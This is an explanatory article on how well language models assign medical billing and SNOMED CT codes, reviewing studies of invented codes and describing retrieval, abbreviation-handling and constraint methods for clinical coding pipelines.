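Soroush and colleagues tested this in December 2023. They took every billing code that the Mount Sinai health system in New York had used in a year, gave each model the official description, and asked for the code. The codes came from two versions of ICD and from CPT, the American system for coding procedures. This task should be easier than coding a note, because there is no clinical text to interpret. The table shows how often the latest version of each model gave exactly the right code.

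| Model | ICD-9-CM (7,697 codes) | ICD-10-CM (15,950 codes) | CPT (3,673 codes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

About two thirds of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM codes were wrong, and 18.5% of those wrong codes did not exist, so roughly 12% of all the codes it gave did not exist. Many of its other errors were close to the correct code. In 42% of the wrong codes, the longest run of characters that matched the correct code was three, the length of an ICD category.

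These percentages give a rare code the same weight as a common one. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time on a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted towards those the hospitals used most. Soroush and colleagues think common codes appear more often in the training text. They did not let the models search a list and used no real notes. OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced these models, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

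In *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) ran a similar test at the University of Udine on eight open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the right code for 4,007 of 12,542 ICD-10 descriptions (31.9%), but for only 91 of 30,966 ICD-11 descriptions (0.3%). Lunardi and colleagues attribute the lower score to how recent ICD-11 is and how little of it appears in training text. A hospital moving to ICD-11 therefore cannot assume that a model will be as accurate as it was on ICD-10.

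Larger models generally did better, but a large model could still do poorly. Qwen2.5 72B, which is slightly larger than the Llama model, got 3.1% of the ICD-10 codes right with a plain request and 17.6% when told to reason step by step. MedGemma 27B, a model specialised for medicine, reached only 7.2%.

The researchers also reversed the task by giving the Llama model an ICD-10 code and asking for its description. It reproduced 2,131 descriptions exactly. For 1,189 of these, it had failed to produce the code when given the description, whereas a lookup table would have worked equally well in both directions.

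Its wrong codes, like those of the other models, were usually closer to the right ones in the hierarchy than chance would explain. This held in 90.6% of the combinations of model, classification and task. Unlike Soroush and colleagues, the Udine group found that how often people use a code only weakly predicted whether a model got it right. The group did not test commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

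There is less evidence on SNOMED CT. Schmid, Salgado and colleagues (2025), in *Are Today’s Large Language Models Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding*, asked seven models for the names and identifiers of 22 items from a COVID-19 data set. ChatGPT-4o did best, getting both right in 31% of its answers, and every model invented something. With only 22 items, the percentage could easily be far off.

### A test on discharge summaries

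The most detailed study of invented SNOMED CT codes is *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The study used the 272 discharge summaries from Hardman and colleagues' entity linking challenge, with new labels. The test set was 68 of these summaries, with 24,087 labelled mentions, and the rest were for training systems that need examples.

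Each model worked in four settings:

- **Exact mentions:** the model received the note and the position of every mention, and had only to supply the codes.
- **End to end:** it received only the note, and had to find each mention, give its position by counting characters, and supply a code.
- **Mention text:** it had to find the mentions and supply codes, but could identify a mention by its wording, for example as the third "hypertension" in the note.
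- **Retrieval:** it found the mentions, a search program proposed five SNOMED CT concepts for each, and the model chose one.

Born and colleagues counted a code as invented if it was not in the March 2025 US edition. They report invented codes both as a percentage of all the codes a model wrote and as a percentage of its distinct codes, which counts each code once however often the model used it. Suppose a model writes 10 different invented codes once each and uses 30 real codes a total of 90 times. Invented codes then make up 10% of the 100 codes it wrote, but 25% of its 40 distinct codes.

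| Setting | Model | Share of all codes invented | Share of distinct codes invented | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mentions | GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | not given |
| Exact mentions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | not given |
| Exact mentions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | not given |
| End to end | GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| End to end | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% | 2.6% |
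| End to end | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 1.8% |
| Mention text | GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 55.4% |
| Mention text | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 61.2% |
| Mention text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 44.1% |
| Retrieval | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Retrieval | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 22.6% |
| Retrieval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 22.1% |

Without retrieval, the models invented about 11% to 19% of all the codes they wrote, and about 19% to 55% of the distinct codes. The paper's conclusion gives only the higher range, as the share of identifiers "produced" by the models. The lower range is the relevant one for estimating how many entries in a record would be false.

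The abstract also states that giving the models the exact mentions made them invent codes more often, but the table only weakly supports this. The share of all codes that were invented was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than in the other settings without retrieval, and for Opus it was no higher than in the end-to-end setting. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because a model that was unsure could answer with a row of zeros in the end-to-end setting but had to supply a code for every mention when given exact mentions.

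The exact-mention setting is still useful because it tests whether a model knows the code separately from whether it finds the mention. Of every 100 codes that Opus wrote there, about 14 were invented, 45 were right, and 41 were real codes for the wrong concept. Removing the invented codes would leave 86, of which 52% would be right. For GPT-5.2, about 14 were invented, 30 were right, and 56 were real but wrong. For Sonnet, about 19 were invented, 39 were right, and 42 were real but wrong.

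Some of those codes marked wrong may be acceptable. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival product, and they used the company's engine to help relabel the test data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the engine's labels as mistaken. In one summary, the label for "Na" changed from "Blood sodium measurement" to "Sodium measurement, serum", so a model that gave the original answer would now be marked wrong.

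The authors acknowledge that this favours their own system, which scored an F1 of 89.9%, and that the comparison is not fair. KIRI, an open-source program that won the original challenge, reached 77.6% after training on the new labels. The counts of invented codes are much less prone to this bias, because whether a code exists does not depend on who labelled the notes.

### What kinds of codes the models invented

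Nearly all the invented codes were malformed, meaning that they broke SNOMED CT's rules for identifiers. The paper's conclusion gives the share as roughly one third, but its tables show a much higher one. For Opus with exact mentions, 34.5% of distinct codes were invented and 34.1% were malformed, so about 99% of the invented codes were malformed. In the other settings without retrieval, the share was between 96% and 99%. The usual fault was a wrong check digit, so a simple calculation would catch most of these codes.

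Retired codes are harder to notice. Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes were once valid but are now inactive. These are counted separately from the invented codes because the US edition still lists retired concepts. The percentages are shares of all distinct codes in the paper's table, but its conclusion describes them as shares of the erroneous codes.

GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from the wrong vocabulary. For "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, it gave the correct LOINC code, 787-2, instead of a SNOMED CT code. Elsewhere it gave "MCV" a LOINC code for tumour size.

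All three models also mixed codes from different extensions, which a hospital's own edition may lack. With exact mentions, Opus used codes from the NHS and from Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. Across the three models, about a dozen of the extensions did not exist.

Short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, MCH and RDW, had the most invented codes. The labels covered procedures, body structures and measurements as well as diseases. The paper gives no separate figure for diagnoses, and that rate could be lower.

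The models invented slightly more codes for concepts that are rare in discharge summaries and for very specific concepts, but both correlations were tiny (about 0.04 and 0.09). They also invented codes for wordings that do have a SNOMED CT concept. Born and colleagues examined the 100 wordings that led to the most invented codes for each model and setting without retrieval. At least half of these wordings had a real concept in the reference labels, and in the exact-mention setting all of them did.

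### Why retrieval removed the inventions but not the errors

Retrieval nearly eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each, Opus for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and Sonnet for "foot drop". F1 was still only 19% to 23%, because a model can choose the wrong candidate, and it cannot choose the right concept if that concept is not among the five candidates.

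The paper also measures how far the characters that a model links to each concept overlap with those in the reference labels. Retrieval was the best setting for all three models on this measure, so the results do not show that it made them worse at coding. Opus scored 14.6% with retrieval, compared with 9.0% when it supplied its own codes for the mention text. With partial credit for concepts of similar meaning, the scores were 45.4% and 27.3%.

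The F1 scores for the mention-text setting, 61% without retrieval and 23% with it, also may not measure the same thing. Opus had a recall of 55% there, although it gave the right code for only 45% of mentions when it received all of them. Born and colleagues describe that recall as missing nearly half of all mentions, so it may count mentions found, whether or not the code was right.

The study also tested only one simple search. It compared each mention with the full names of concepts and not with their synonyms, so "RDW" had to match a long formal name. It always returned five candidates, and the researchers did not try to improve it because they were mainly interested in invented codes. Better searches can give much better results. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models scored an F1 above 0.8 when they chose ICPC-2 primary care codes from a search engine's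 results, though ICPC-2 is much smaller than SNOMED CT.

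## Choosing the target vocabulary and preparing the text

A search program can return only concepts from the vocabulary it searches, and its results depend on the text it receives. Before mapping anything, a hospital therefore has to decide what counts as a correct code, and then turn clinicians' shorthand into text that the search can match.

### Purpose, vocabulary and edition

Most of the other choices depend on what the codes are for. SNOMED CT is the better target for a record that clinicians will use to treat the patient, because it keeps more detail. For payment and national statistics, the ICD's broader groups work better. A hospital that needs both should usually store the SNOMED CT concept first, since nobody can recover the extra detail from an ICD code later. It should also keep the original wording, because the right ICD code may depend on context that the concept leaves out.

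The mapping program and the hospital's record system need to use the same edition of SNOMED CT and receive updates together. If the record system holds the UK edition, a program that searches the US edition can propose real concepts that the system will reject.

### What the rules require

The NHS in England requires both vocabularies. NHS England's *SNOMED CT* (2016), an official information standard, gave general practices until April 2018 to adopt SNOMED CT. Hospitals, mental health and community services, dentists and optometrists had until April 2020 to use it in all electronic records and messages about a patient's care. Social care has no deadline. According to NHS England's *Clinical coding* (2023), a guide for general practices, hospital services were still adopting SNOMED CT three years after their deadline.

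English hospitals must also assign ICD-10 codes to all admitted patients, including day cases, following NHS England's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition for Morbidity Coding* (2024). Where these standards differ from WHO's instructions, the English standards take precedence. A model can therefore apply WHO's rules correctly and still give the wrong code for the NHS.

In the United States, the federal law HIPAA requires ICD-10-CM codes for diagnoses on electronic insurance claims. The current coding rules from CMS and NCHS apply from October 2026 to September 2027. Coders must choose the most specific code the record supports and give it in full. For example, I21 alone is invalid because ICD-10-CM divides it further.

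EU countries use their own versions of ICD-10, such as Germany's and Sweden's. The European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, requires the European Commission to specify coding systems for a common record format. Countries are due to start exchanging patient summaries in this format in March 2029, so a system built for one country's codes may soon need a second target vocabulary.

Some clinicians now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. English guidance encourages these tools to produce clinical codes but does not clearly require it. NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes automated coding as an opportunity. NHS England's more detailed *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, last updated in July 2026 according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, lists linking terms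 to clinical codes as a possible function and advises buyers to specify standards such as SNOMED CT and to ask whether users can review the codes.

NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers. Its notice to them, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), lists "suggested structured coding" among the features that products "may include". A hospital that needs coded diagnoses should require them in its contract, since a registered product may not provide them.

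### Which concepts to allow, and how much detail

Searching all of SNOMED CT for a diagnosis can lead to mistakes, because it also contains procedures, organisms and body parts. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, rheumatologists coded only the clinical findings in outpatient letters from Salford. In January 2017, SNOMED CT had 107,465 clinical findings, which include diseases and symptoms. Limiting the search to clinical findings would have ruled out "Chin structure" as the code for a wound on the chin.

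Restricting the search can also rule out correct answers. In the Seoul texts of Lee and colleagues, 35% of the concepts were disorders and 38% were procedures. A search limited to clinical findings would have missed the procedures.

The Salford coders had to choose the most specific concept that the text supported. If a line mentioned both inflammatory arthritis and psoriasis, they had to choose "inflammatory arthritis", even though a doctor might well suspect psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease linked to psoriasis. They could code cataract from "cataract surgery", which names the disease, but could not code any diagnosis from "eye surgery". A language model needs the same rule, because it can easily add a likely diagnosis that no doctor has made.

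Less detailed codes are sometimes enough. For example, a researcher who wants to find everyone with arthritis doesn't need the exact codes that a department would need to find patients with one subtype of rheumatoid arthritis.

### Whether to combine concepts

Combining concepts preserves details that no single concept covers. The Salford coders were allowed to combine concepts only when SNOMED CT had no single concept with the full meaning. For example, they could not build "severe asthma" from "asthma" and "severe", because it has its own concept (370221004).

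Automated systems typically return a list of codes without the relationships between them, so separate codes for pancreatitis and infection do not show that the infection caused the pancreatitis. If the record system cannot store that link, a single broader concept is probably safer. Two separate diagnoses, however, always need two codes.

### When nothing fits

When Lee and colleagues' panel fell back on a broader concept, it recorded that the match was inexact. A patient coded this way still appears in broad searches, but more detail is lost the further up the hierarchy the coder has to go. The Salford panel accepted "Tenosynovitis", inflammation of a tendon's sheath, for a line that also gave the side and site. It rejected "Disorder of colon" for "Mild colitis", but in that case the coder had overlooked the closer concept "Colitis".

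NHS England advises general practices to use free text when they cannot find a suitable code, and to ask their software supplier about adding one. It discourages codes that only one practice uses, because they cause problems when practices share records. It also warns against using free text to change the meaning of a code. If a doctor enters the code for type 2 diabetes and types "unlikely" beside it, software will still count the patient as diabetic.

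A reasonable compromise is to store the broader concept with the original words and mark the match as inexact. If the only broader concept is too vague to be useful, the diagnosis can stay uncoded. The permitted answers for a language model need to include "no match", since otherwise it has to supply a code even when none is right.

It helps to write all these decisions down briefly. Lamarche and Zouag (2026), in *UMCR*, compared three ways of giving a language model the rules for a coding task: a single phrase describing what to look for, the full guideline documents, and a short structured summary of the rules. They used four data sets, one of which targeted SNOMED CT. The summary gave the highest F1 on all four, by an average of 4 points over the single phrase and 3.25 points over the full documents. The gain is modest, and F1 here measures how well the model followed each data set's rules,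 so the result can't show whether those rules suited a hospital's purpose.

### Splitting and translating the text

A line such as "Anxiety and depression" needs two codes, 48694002 for anxiety and 35489007 for depressive disorder. If the software treats the line as one diagnosis, it may code only the anxiety, and a search for patients with depression will then miss this patient. People find such lines hard too. The two Salford coders gave identical codes for 82% of lines with one finding and 8% of lines with several. Part of this gap comes from the study's definitions, because it counted a line as having one finding only if both coders had given it a single code.

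Splitting at every "and" or comma causes other errors. It breaks up "hand, foot and mouth disease", which is one disease. It also splits "wounds on the left eyelid and chin" so that "chin" has no diagnosis attached unless the software repeats the word "wound". The simplest remedy is for clinicians to put each diagnosis on its own line, and the Salford researchers suggest that future guidelines for letters should recommend this.

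Many of the Seoul texts mixed Korean and English, so Lee and colleagues' system translates the Korean before it searches the English names of concepts. It leaves clinical terms, drug names and procedures unchanged if they are already in English. The researchers instruct the model only to translate, which should make it less likely to add an interpretation the doctor did not write. If the model mistranslates the name of a disease, the later steps can produce a valid code for the wrong disease.

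### Expanding abbreviations

Many abbreviations have several meanings, and the department often shows which one the doctor intended. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to expand abbreviations, giving it each text with the name of the department and a category such as "medication" or "symptom". For a cardiology patient, it would expand "PCI" to "percutaneous coronary intervention", a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery. If the meaning was still unclear, the model could search the web.

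For "ESKD on NIPD", the system worked as follows:

1. The translation step left the text unchanged because it was already in English.
2. The next step expanded both abbreviations. ESKD is end-stage kidney disease, and NIPD is nightly intermittent peritoneal dialysis, which filters the blood overnight using the lining of the abdomen.
3. The search returned 20 candidates. The two correct concepts were first and fifth on the list.

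A program that kept only the first candidate would have lost one of the two concepts. Expanding only "ESKD" would probably have lost the dialysis, and expanding "NIPD" without checking the context could have caused a serious error, because in obstetrics it can mean non-invasive prenatal diagnosis. A search limited to clinical findings would also have missed the dialysis, which is a procedure.

The second example comes from a Salford letter. The line begins "STEMI (November 2012)", meaning an infarction with ST elevation, and continues "severe occlusion RAD stented". It then lists disease in the LAD and the circumflex, which are both coronary arteries. "RAD" must be an artery too, since it was blocked and stented. IMO Concept Tagger, a commercial program, matched it to "reactive airway disease" and added the code for that condition (991000119106), so the patient's codes wrongly included a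 lung problem.

Knowing the department would not have prevented this mistake, because the letter came from a rheumatology clinic, where neither meaning is an obvious choice. The words "occlusion" and "stented" make the meaning clear. Software should therefore expand abbreviations before it splits a line, or at least keep the whole line available. "LAD" clearly means the left anterior descending artery when it appears next to "circumflex", but on its own it could also mean lymphadenopathy, or swollen lymph nodes.

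Lower-case abbreviations are even harder when they look like ordinary words. Lee and colleagues give the examples of "who" and "bid", which means "twice a day" in a prescription. They did not test the translation and abbreviation steps separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the system's results.

### Marking negation, doubt and family history

The software has to label each mention of a disease as present, absent, suspected, past or belonging to a relative, and store that label with the code. If it passes only "pneumonia" from "No evidence of pneumonia" to the search, the record will show that the patient has pneumonia, even if the search finds the correct code for the term. Similarly, "mother had breast cancer" would be recorded as the patient's own diagnosis.

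NHS England warns that AI tools that write notes from recorded conversations may mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. For example, if a patient asks "What if it's cancer?", the tool could record cancer as a diagnosis.

Uncertain diagnoses need particular care because the ICD rules for coding them vary from place to place. The table shows what a coder should record for two such diagnoses, according to NHS England and according to CMS and NCHS.

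| Wording | England, admitted patients | United States, inpatients at discharge | United States, outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable myocardial infarction | Myocardial infarction (I21.9) | Myocardial infarction | Symptoms or abnormal findings |
| Abdominal pain, likely appendicitis | Abdominal pain (R10.4) | Appendicitis | Abdominal pain |

In England, a coder can record the disease if the doctor writes "probable", but not if the doctor writes "likely". American hospitals code both as if the diagnosis were established, except for HIV, where they code only confirmed cases. Software should keep the doctor's exact word, because an English coder can't apply the rule if both words have been replaced with a general label such as "suspected".

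### Past conditions

The Salford line also shows why dates matter. The letters were written between 2013 and 2017, so an infarction in November 2012 was already past ICD-10's 28-day limit for acute infarctions. The reference standard still lists it as "Acute ST segment elevation myocardial infarction". This was correct under the study's rules, which left out words such as "previous", but in a patient's record the code would need the date beside it.

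For a hospital stay, CMS and NCHS also tell coders to leave out earlier diagnoses that have no bearing on the current stay, unless hospital policy requires them. If a past illness or family history affects current care, coders may add a history code from Z80 to Z87. For example, if a patient with a broken hip had pneumonia five years ago, a system that links every mention to SNOMED CT should still find the pneumonia and mark it as past, but the ICD codes for the stay would normally omit it.

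The English rule is similar. NHS England defines a co-morbidity as a condition that exists alongside the one being treated and affects how staff manage the patient's current episode of care. Coders must include certain listed conditions whenever the record for the current stay mentions them. The consultant decides whether other conditions are relevant.

Coders in England are not supposed to search earlier stays for diagnoses to add. A language model that receives the patient's whole record can easily do this, so the software has to mark which notes belong to the current stay. Some hospital systems also copy co-morbidities forward automatically. If the current notes do not mention them, the coder has to ask the consultant whether they still apply.

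## Finding the matching concept

Once the text is ready, the software has to match a short phrase such as "heart attack" to one of more than 360,000 concepts. Many systems do this in two steps. A fast search proposes candidates, and a slower method, often a language model, chooses one. For common phrases, the search alone may be enough.

### Looking up the words

The simplest search is a dictionary lookup, which compares the phrase with every name and synonym in the terminology and returns the concept with an exact match. "Heart attack" is a listed synonym, so the lookup returns 22298006. This method takes very little computation, gives the same answer every time and can return only codes that are in the terminology.

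A lookup fails when nobody has listed the wording, as with the misspelt "tortous aorta". Developers can also accept near matches, which they find by counting the letters two phrases share in the same order. One common score doubles that count and divides it by the total number of letters in both phrases. "Tortous aorta" and "tortuous aorta" share 12 letters, which gives 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. "Hypothyroidism" (an underactive thyroid) and "hyperthyroidism" (an overactive one) share 13, which gives 26 ÷ 29 = 0.90. A program that accepts scores above 0.95 corrects the misspelling and does not confuse the two diseases. With a limit of 0.85, it could replace one thyroid disease with the other.

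Wordings with several meanings are a harder problem, because a plain lookup uses only the phrase. Gibboni's *Meet the winners of the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* describes a partial solution by KIRI, a team from an Israeli research institute. Their dictionary stores each wording with the heading of the section where it appears, so "stable" can map to different concepts under different headings. The team filled the dictionary from notes that people had already labelled and from SNOMED CT's own names, with extra synonyms from OMOP. They then added variants by applying simple language rules and reordering words. If two matches overlap, the program keeps the longer one, so it chooses "acute kidney injury" over "kidney injury".

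### Searching by meaning

An embedding search can match phrases that have no words in common. An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, and is trained to give phrases with similar meanings vectors that are close together. The program calculates the vectors for all the concept names in advance. For each new mention, it calculates a vector and looks for the nearest concept vectors.

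Most systems measure nearness by cosine similarity. They multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the results and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses vectors of three invented numbers. "Heart attack" has the vector (3, 4, 0), and every vector has a length of 5.

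| Concept | Vector | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | (4, 3, 0) | (12 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25 | 0.96 |
| Panic attack | (0, 4, 3) | (0 + 16 + 0) ÷ 25 | 0.64 |
| Fracture of ankle | (0, 0, 5) | (0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 25 | 0 |

The search puts "Myocardial infarction" first, although it shares no words with the mention. A search that counted shared words would have ranked "Panic attack" higher.

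Embedding search typically errs by returning a related concept with a different meaning. Acute and chronic forms of a disease, or the left and right sides of the body, appear in very similar sentences, so their vectors can be close together. Abbreviations give the embedding model little information about meaning. Some vector is also always nearest, so the search returns candidates even for nonsense unless the developer sets a minimum similarity.

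Some systems match terms by both their embeddings and their spelling. Peña Gnecco, Serrano and colleagues used SapBERT, an embedding model trained on medical synonyms, and reordered its results using two measures of spelling similarity. In BioNNE-L, a 2025 competition that used UMLS concepts, their system ranked the right concept first for 70% of mentions and in the top five for 80%.

### Choosing from the candidates

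A language model can take account of the rest of the sentence, which a search on the mention alone leaves out. The program gives it the mention, the surrounding text and the list of candidates, and asks it to choose one or none. If the right concept is not on the list, the model cannot choose it, so two numbers determine the result:

share coded correctly = share with the right concept on the list × share of those where the model picks it

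*A Two-Stage Pipeline for Linking Clinical Notes to SNOMED CT* (Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) gives enough information to work out both for a system built at the University of Udine. The system uses embedding search to compare each mention with SNOMED CT's names and synonyms, and keeps the ten nearest concepts. Mistral 7B, a small open language model that the group trained further on labelled notes, then uses the context to choose among them.

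The search included the right concept among its ten candidates for 94.9% of mentions, and the language model's final choice was right for 89.1%. The model therefore chose correctly about 94% of the time when the right concept was among the candidates (89.1 / 94.9). The search had already ranked the right concept first for 87.0% of mentions, so adding the model raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. A newer and larger model might choose better, but with this search it could not exceed 94.9%.

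The limit is much lower if the candidates come from a small vocabulary. Noori (2026), in *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, took candidates only from concepts that appeared in 204 labelled notes. Another 68 notes contained 4,068 different concepts, and 31% of these were not among the candidates. Most of the missing concepts were rare, so they made up just under 10% of the note-concept pairs that the system had to find. Searching the whole terminology avoids this problem.

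Noori also tested how much context helps by hiding the mention and ranking concepts from the surrounding text alone. Even when the test excluded unavailable concepts, the right one ranked in the top ten only 33% of the time. The method relied on word counts, and a language model would probably do better, but much of the information is clearly in the wording of the mention.

### How long the list should be

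A longer list of candidates is more likely to contain the right concept, but it also contains more similar but wrong concepts that the model could choose. In the Udine system, doubling the list from five candidates to ten raised the share of mentions with the right concept on the list only from 93.9% to 94.9%.

*Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models with candidate lists of different lengths. The test used 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2, the primary care classification. An embedding search over 73,563 terms produced the candidates, and each model could choose one code or none. With ten results, 16% of the expressions had no acceptable code on the list. With 200 results, 13% still had none, partly because some expressions were too vague to have an acceptable code.

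The table gives F1 scores for four of the best models by number of search results.

| Model | 10 results | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.871 |
| o3 | 0.869 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.873 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.864 |

These models gained a little from longer lists, though the researchers ran each test only once, so some of the differences could be chance. Smaller models sometimes got worse. On expressions with an acceptable code on the list, Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 0.876 with ten results to 0.835 with 100. Ten or twenty candidates therefore seem a sensible starting point, and more seem worthwhile only if the developer's tests show that the search often ranks the right concept lower. OpenAI and Google have since released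 newer models, which may perform better with long lists.

Of the 33 models, 28 had an F1 above 0.8, but so did a program that always took the first search result, which scored 0.804. The F1 in this study is also generous, because it counts a missed code only if the model gave no answer when an acceptable code was on the list. A program that always answers has no such misses, and its 0.804 corresponds to being right for about 67% of the expressions.

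Taking the first search result, without a language model, scored 0.804. The best language model improved on that by 0.07. GPT-4o scored 0.427 without a search and about 0.3 higher with one, which was still worse than taking the first result. More expensive models generally did better, but the gains were small for the money. GPT-4.5 preview cost at least 1,000 times as much as GPT-4.1 nano and scored about 10% higher.

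Most models also answered "none" too rarely. In 49% of the wrong answers, an acceptable code was on the list. In 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, but the model gave one anyway. In the remaining 16%, an acceptable code existed but the search had missed it. Language models can also favour options in certain positions on a list, and the study did not test whether this affected the choice of code.

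### Asking for SNOMED CT codes without a search

Two small European studies show how models perform on SNOMED CT when they have to supply the code from memory. Schmid, Bartschke and colleagues (2025), in *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding?*, used 23 items from GECCO, a German data set for COVID-19 research. Their study comes from the same project as the 22-item test by Schmid, Salgado and colleagues, and adds a comparison with two experienced human coders. It scored the codes on an international scale where a lower score means a closer match. The coders averaged 0.68 and GPT-4o, the best model, averaged 2.95. Thirteen of the coders' codes had the same meaning as the item, compared with five of GPT-4o's. The two models that ran on the researchers' own computer, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, produced no correct pairs of name and code.

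In *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues in Switzerland wrote 200 fictitious descriptions of patients arriving at an emergency department and asked Meditron3-70B, an open medical model, for SNOMED CT and ICD-10 codes. Two doctors and three nurses rated only 2% of the responses as acceptable for relevance and completeness, but rated 86% as good for awareness of context. The descriptions covered the patient's complaint before admission, so the 2% probably reflects how well the model worked out a likely diagnosis as well as how well it coded it.

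Both studies used models that are now old. The ICPC-2 results suggest that a search would have helped considerably, and Galland-Decker and colleagues recommend adding one.

### Restricting the answer to valid entries

SNOMED International argues that AI in healthcare is safe only if verified terminology constrains its output. The easiest way to constrain the output is to number the candidate concepts and have the model answer with a number. The program then looks up the matching identifier, so the model never writes it. Any answer that is not a number on the list counts as a failure.

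A stricter method limits what the model can write. Before each piece of text, the program removes every option that could not lead to a valid answer, and the model picks the most probable of those left. For example, after the model has written "222" and "980", the program allows only pieces that continue towards a real identifier, such as 22298006.

Restricting a model's output to codes in the terminology guarantees that the code exists, but it may still be the wrong code, and the error can be harder to detect. A model that has not learned the right identifier may otherwise write one with an incorrect check digit, which software can easily catch. The restriction forces it to write a real identifier instead, perhaps for an unrelated disease. It is therefore safer to restrict the model to a short list of candidates, plus "no match", than to the whole terminology.

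In the ICPC-2 study, instructions alone kept most models to codes on the list, but not very small ones. Llama 3.2 1B answered in the requested format only 1.5% of the time, whereas every model with more than 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) did so at least 93.9% of the time.

### Four passes without the model's own codes

Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, combine several of these methods. They built a set of 1,268 artificial patient records for testing medical AI, starting from questions written for American medical exams. A language model, Kimi 2.5, read each question and listed the diagnoses, with a suggested ICD-10-CM code for each. The pipeline discards any SNOMED CT identifiers that the model proposes and maps the names in four passes. Each pass handles only the diagnoses that the earlier ones left unmapped:

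1. Find a SNOMED CT name or synonym that matches exactly.
2. Take the diagnosis's ICD-10-CM code, find the SNOMED CT concepts that the published cross-map links to it, and choose the one with the most similar name.
3. Accept a SNOMED CT name with nearly the same spelling, if the similarity is at least 0.95.
4. Compare SapBERT vectors and accept the nearest concept if the cosine similarity is at least 0.70.

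After the fourth pass, 88.0% of the 9,623 different diagnoses had been assigned a concept. This figure measures coverage, so it includes any diagnoses that were assigned the wrong concept.

The second and fourth passes are riskier than the others. The second depends on an ICD code that usually came from the language model. The pipeline accepted Kimi's suggested code for 83.2% of the diagnoses it extracted, counting repeats, because the code was real and billable, without checking that it was for the right disease. If the code was for another disease, the second pass could choose only among concepts for that disease. The fourth pass is looser than the third, so it may accept a related disease that the third pass's spelling test rejected.

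Trying the strictest method first limits these risks to names that have no exact match. Park and colleagues also record which method produced each match, so a user can check the riskier ones separately.

### Letting an agent search

The developer fixes the order of the steps in all these systems. An agent is a language model that chooses each tool itself, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. The main tool for this task is a terminology server, a program that holds one edition of SNOMED CT and answers queries about it, such as which concepts match a given phrase or fall under a given concept.

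To map "heart attack in 2015", the agent searches for "heart attack" and gets 22298006, "Myocardial infarction". It then retrieves the concepts beneath this one, finds 1755008, "Old myocardial infarction", and chooses it because the date is in the past. A single search for "heart attack" might not have returned that concept. If a search returns nothing, the agent can expand an abbreviation or try another wording.

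The extra freedom allows new errors. An agent may stop at the first plausible concept, or keep searching until it runs out of permitted steps. It may search differently on each run and return a different code. It can also write the final identifier from memory, so the program should accept only identifiers that the server returned during the search.

Park and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether agents are worth using. They tested three models, GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout, on finding information in their artificial records. In three of the four tasks, the necessary evidence was mostly in one place, and every model did worse working in several steps than answering once, even when given the same text. The fourth task was to assemble a patient's diagnoses from several visits. On that task, agents that searched the record themselves scored 0.14 to 0.34 higher than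 a single answer.

Coding one phrase rarely requires evidence from many places, so a fixed search followed by one choice will probably do as well as an agent for most mentions, and cost less. An agent seems more useful when the fixed search finds nothing suitable.

### The SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge

From December 2023 to March 2024, SNOMED International ran a competition that tested such methods on real hospital notes and drew 553 registered entrants. Hardman and colleagues published the results in 2025, with Rory Davidson of SNOMED International as first author.

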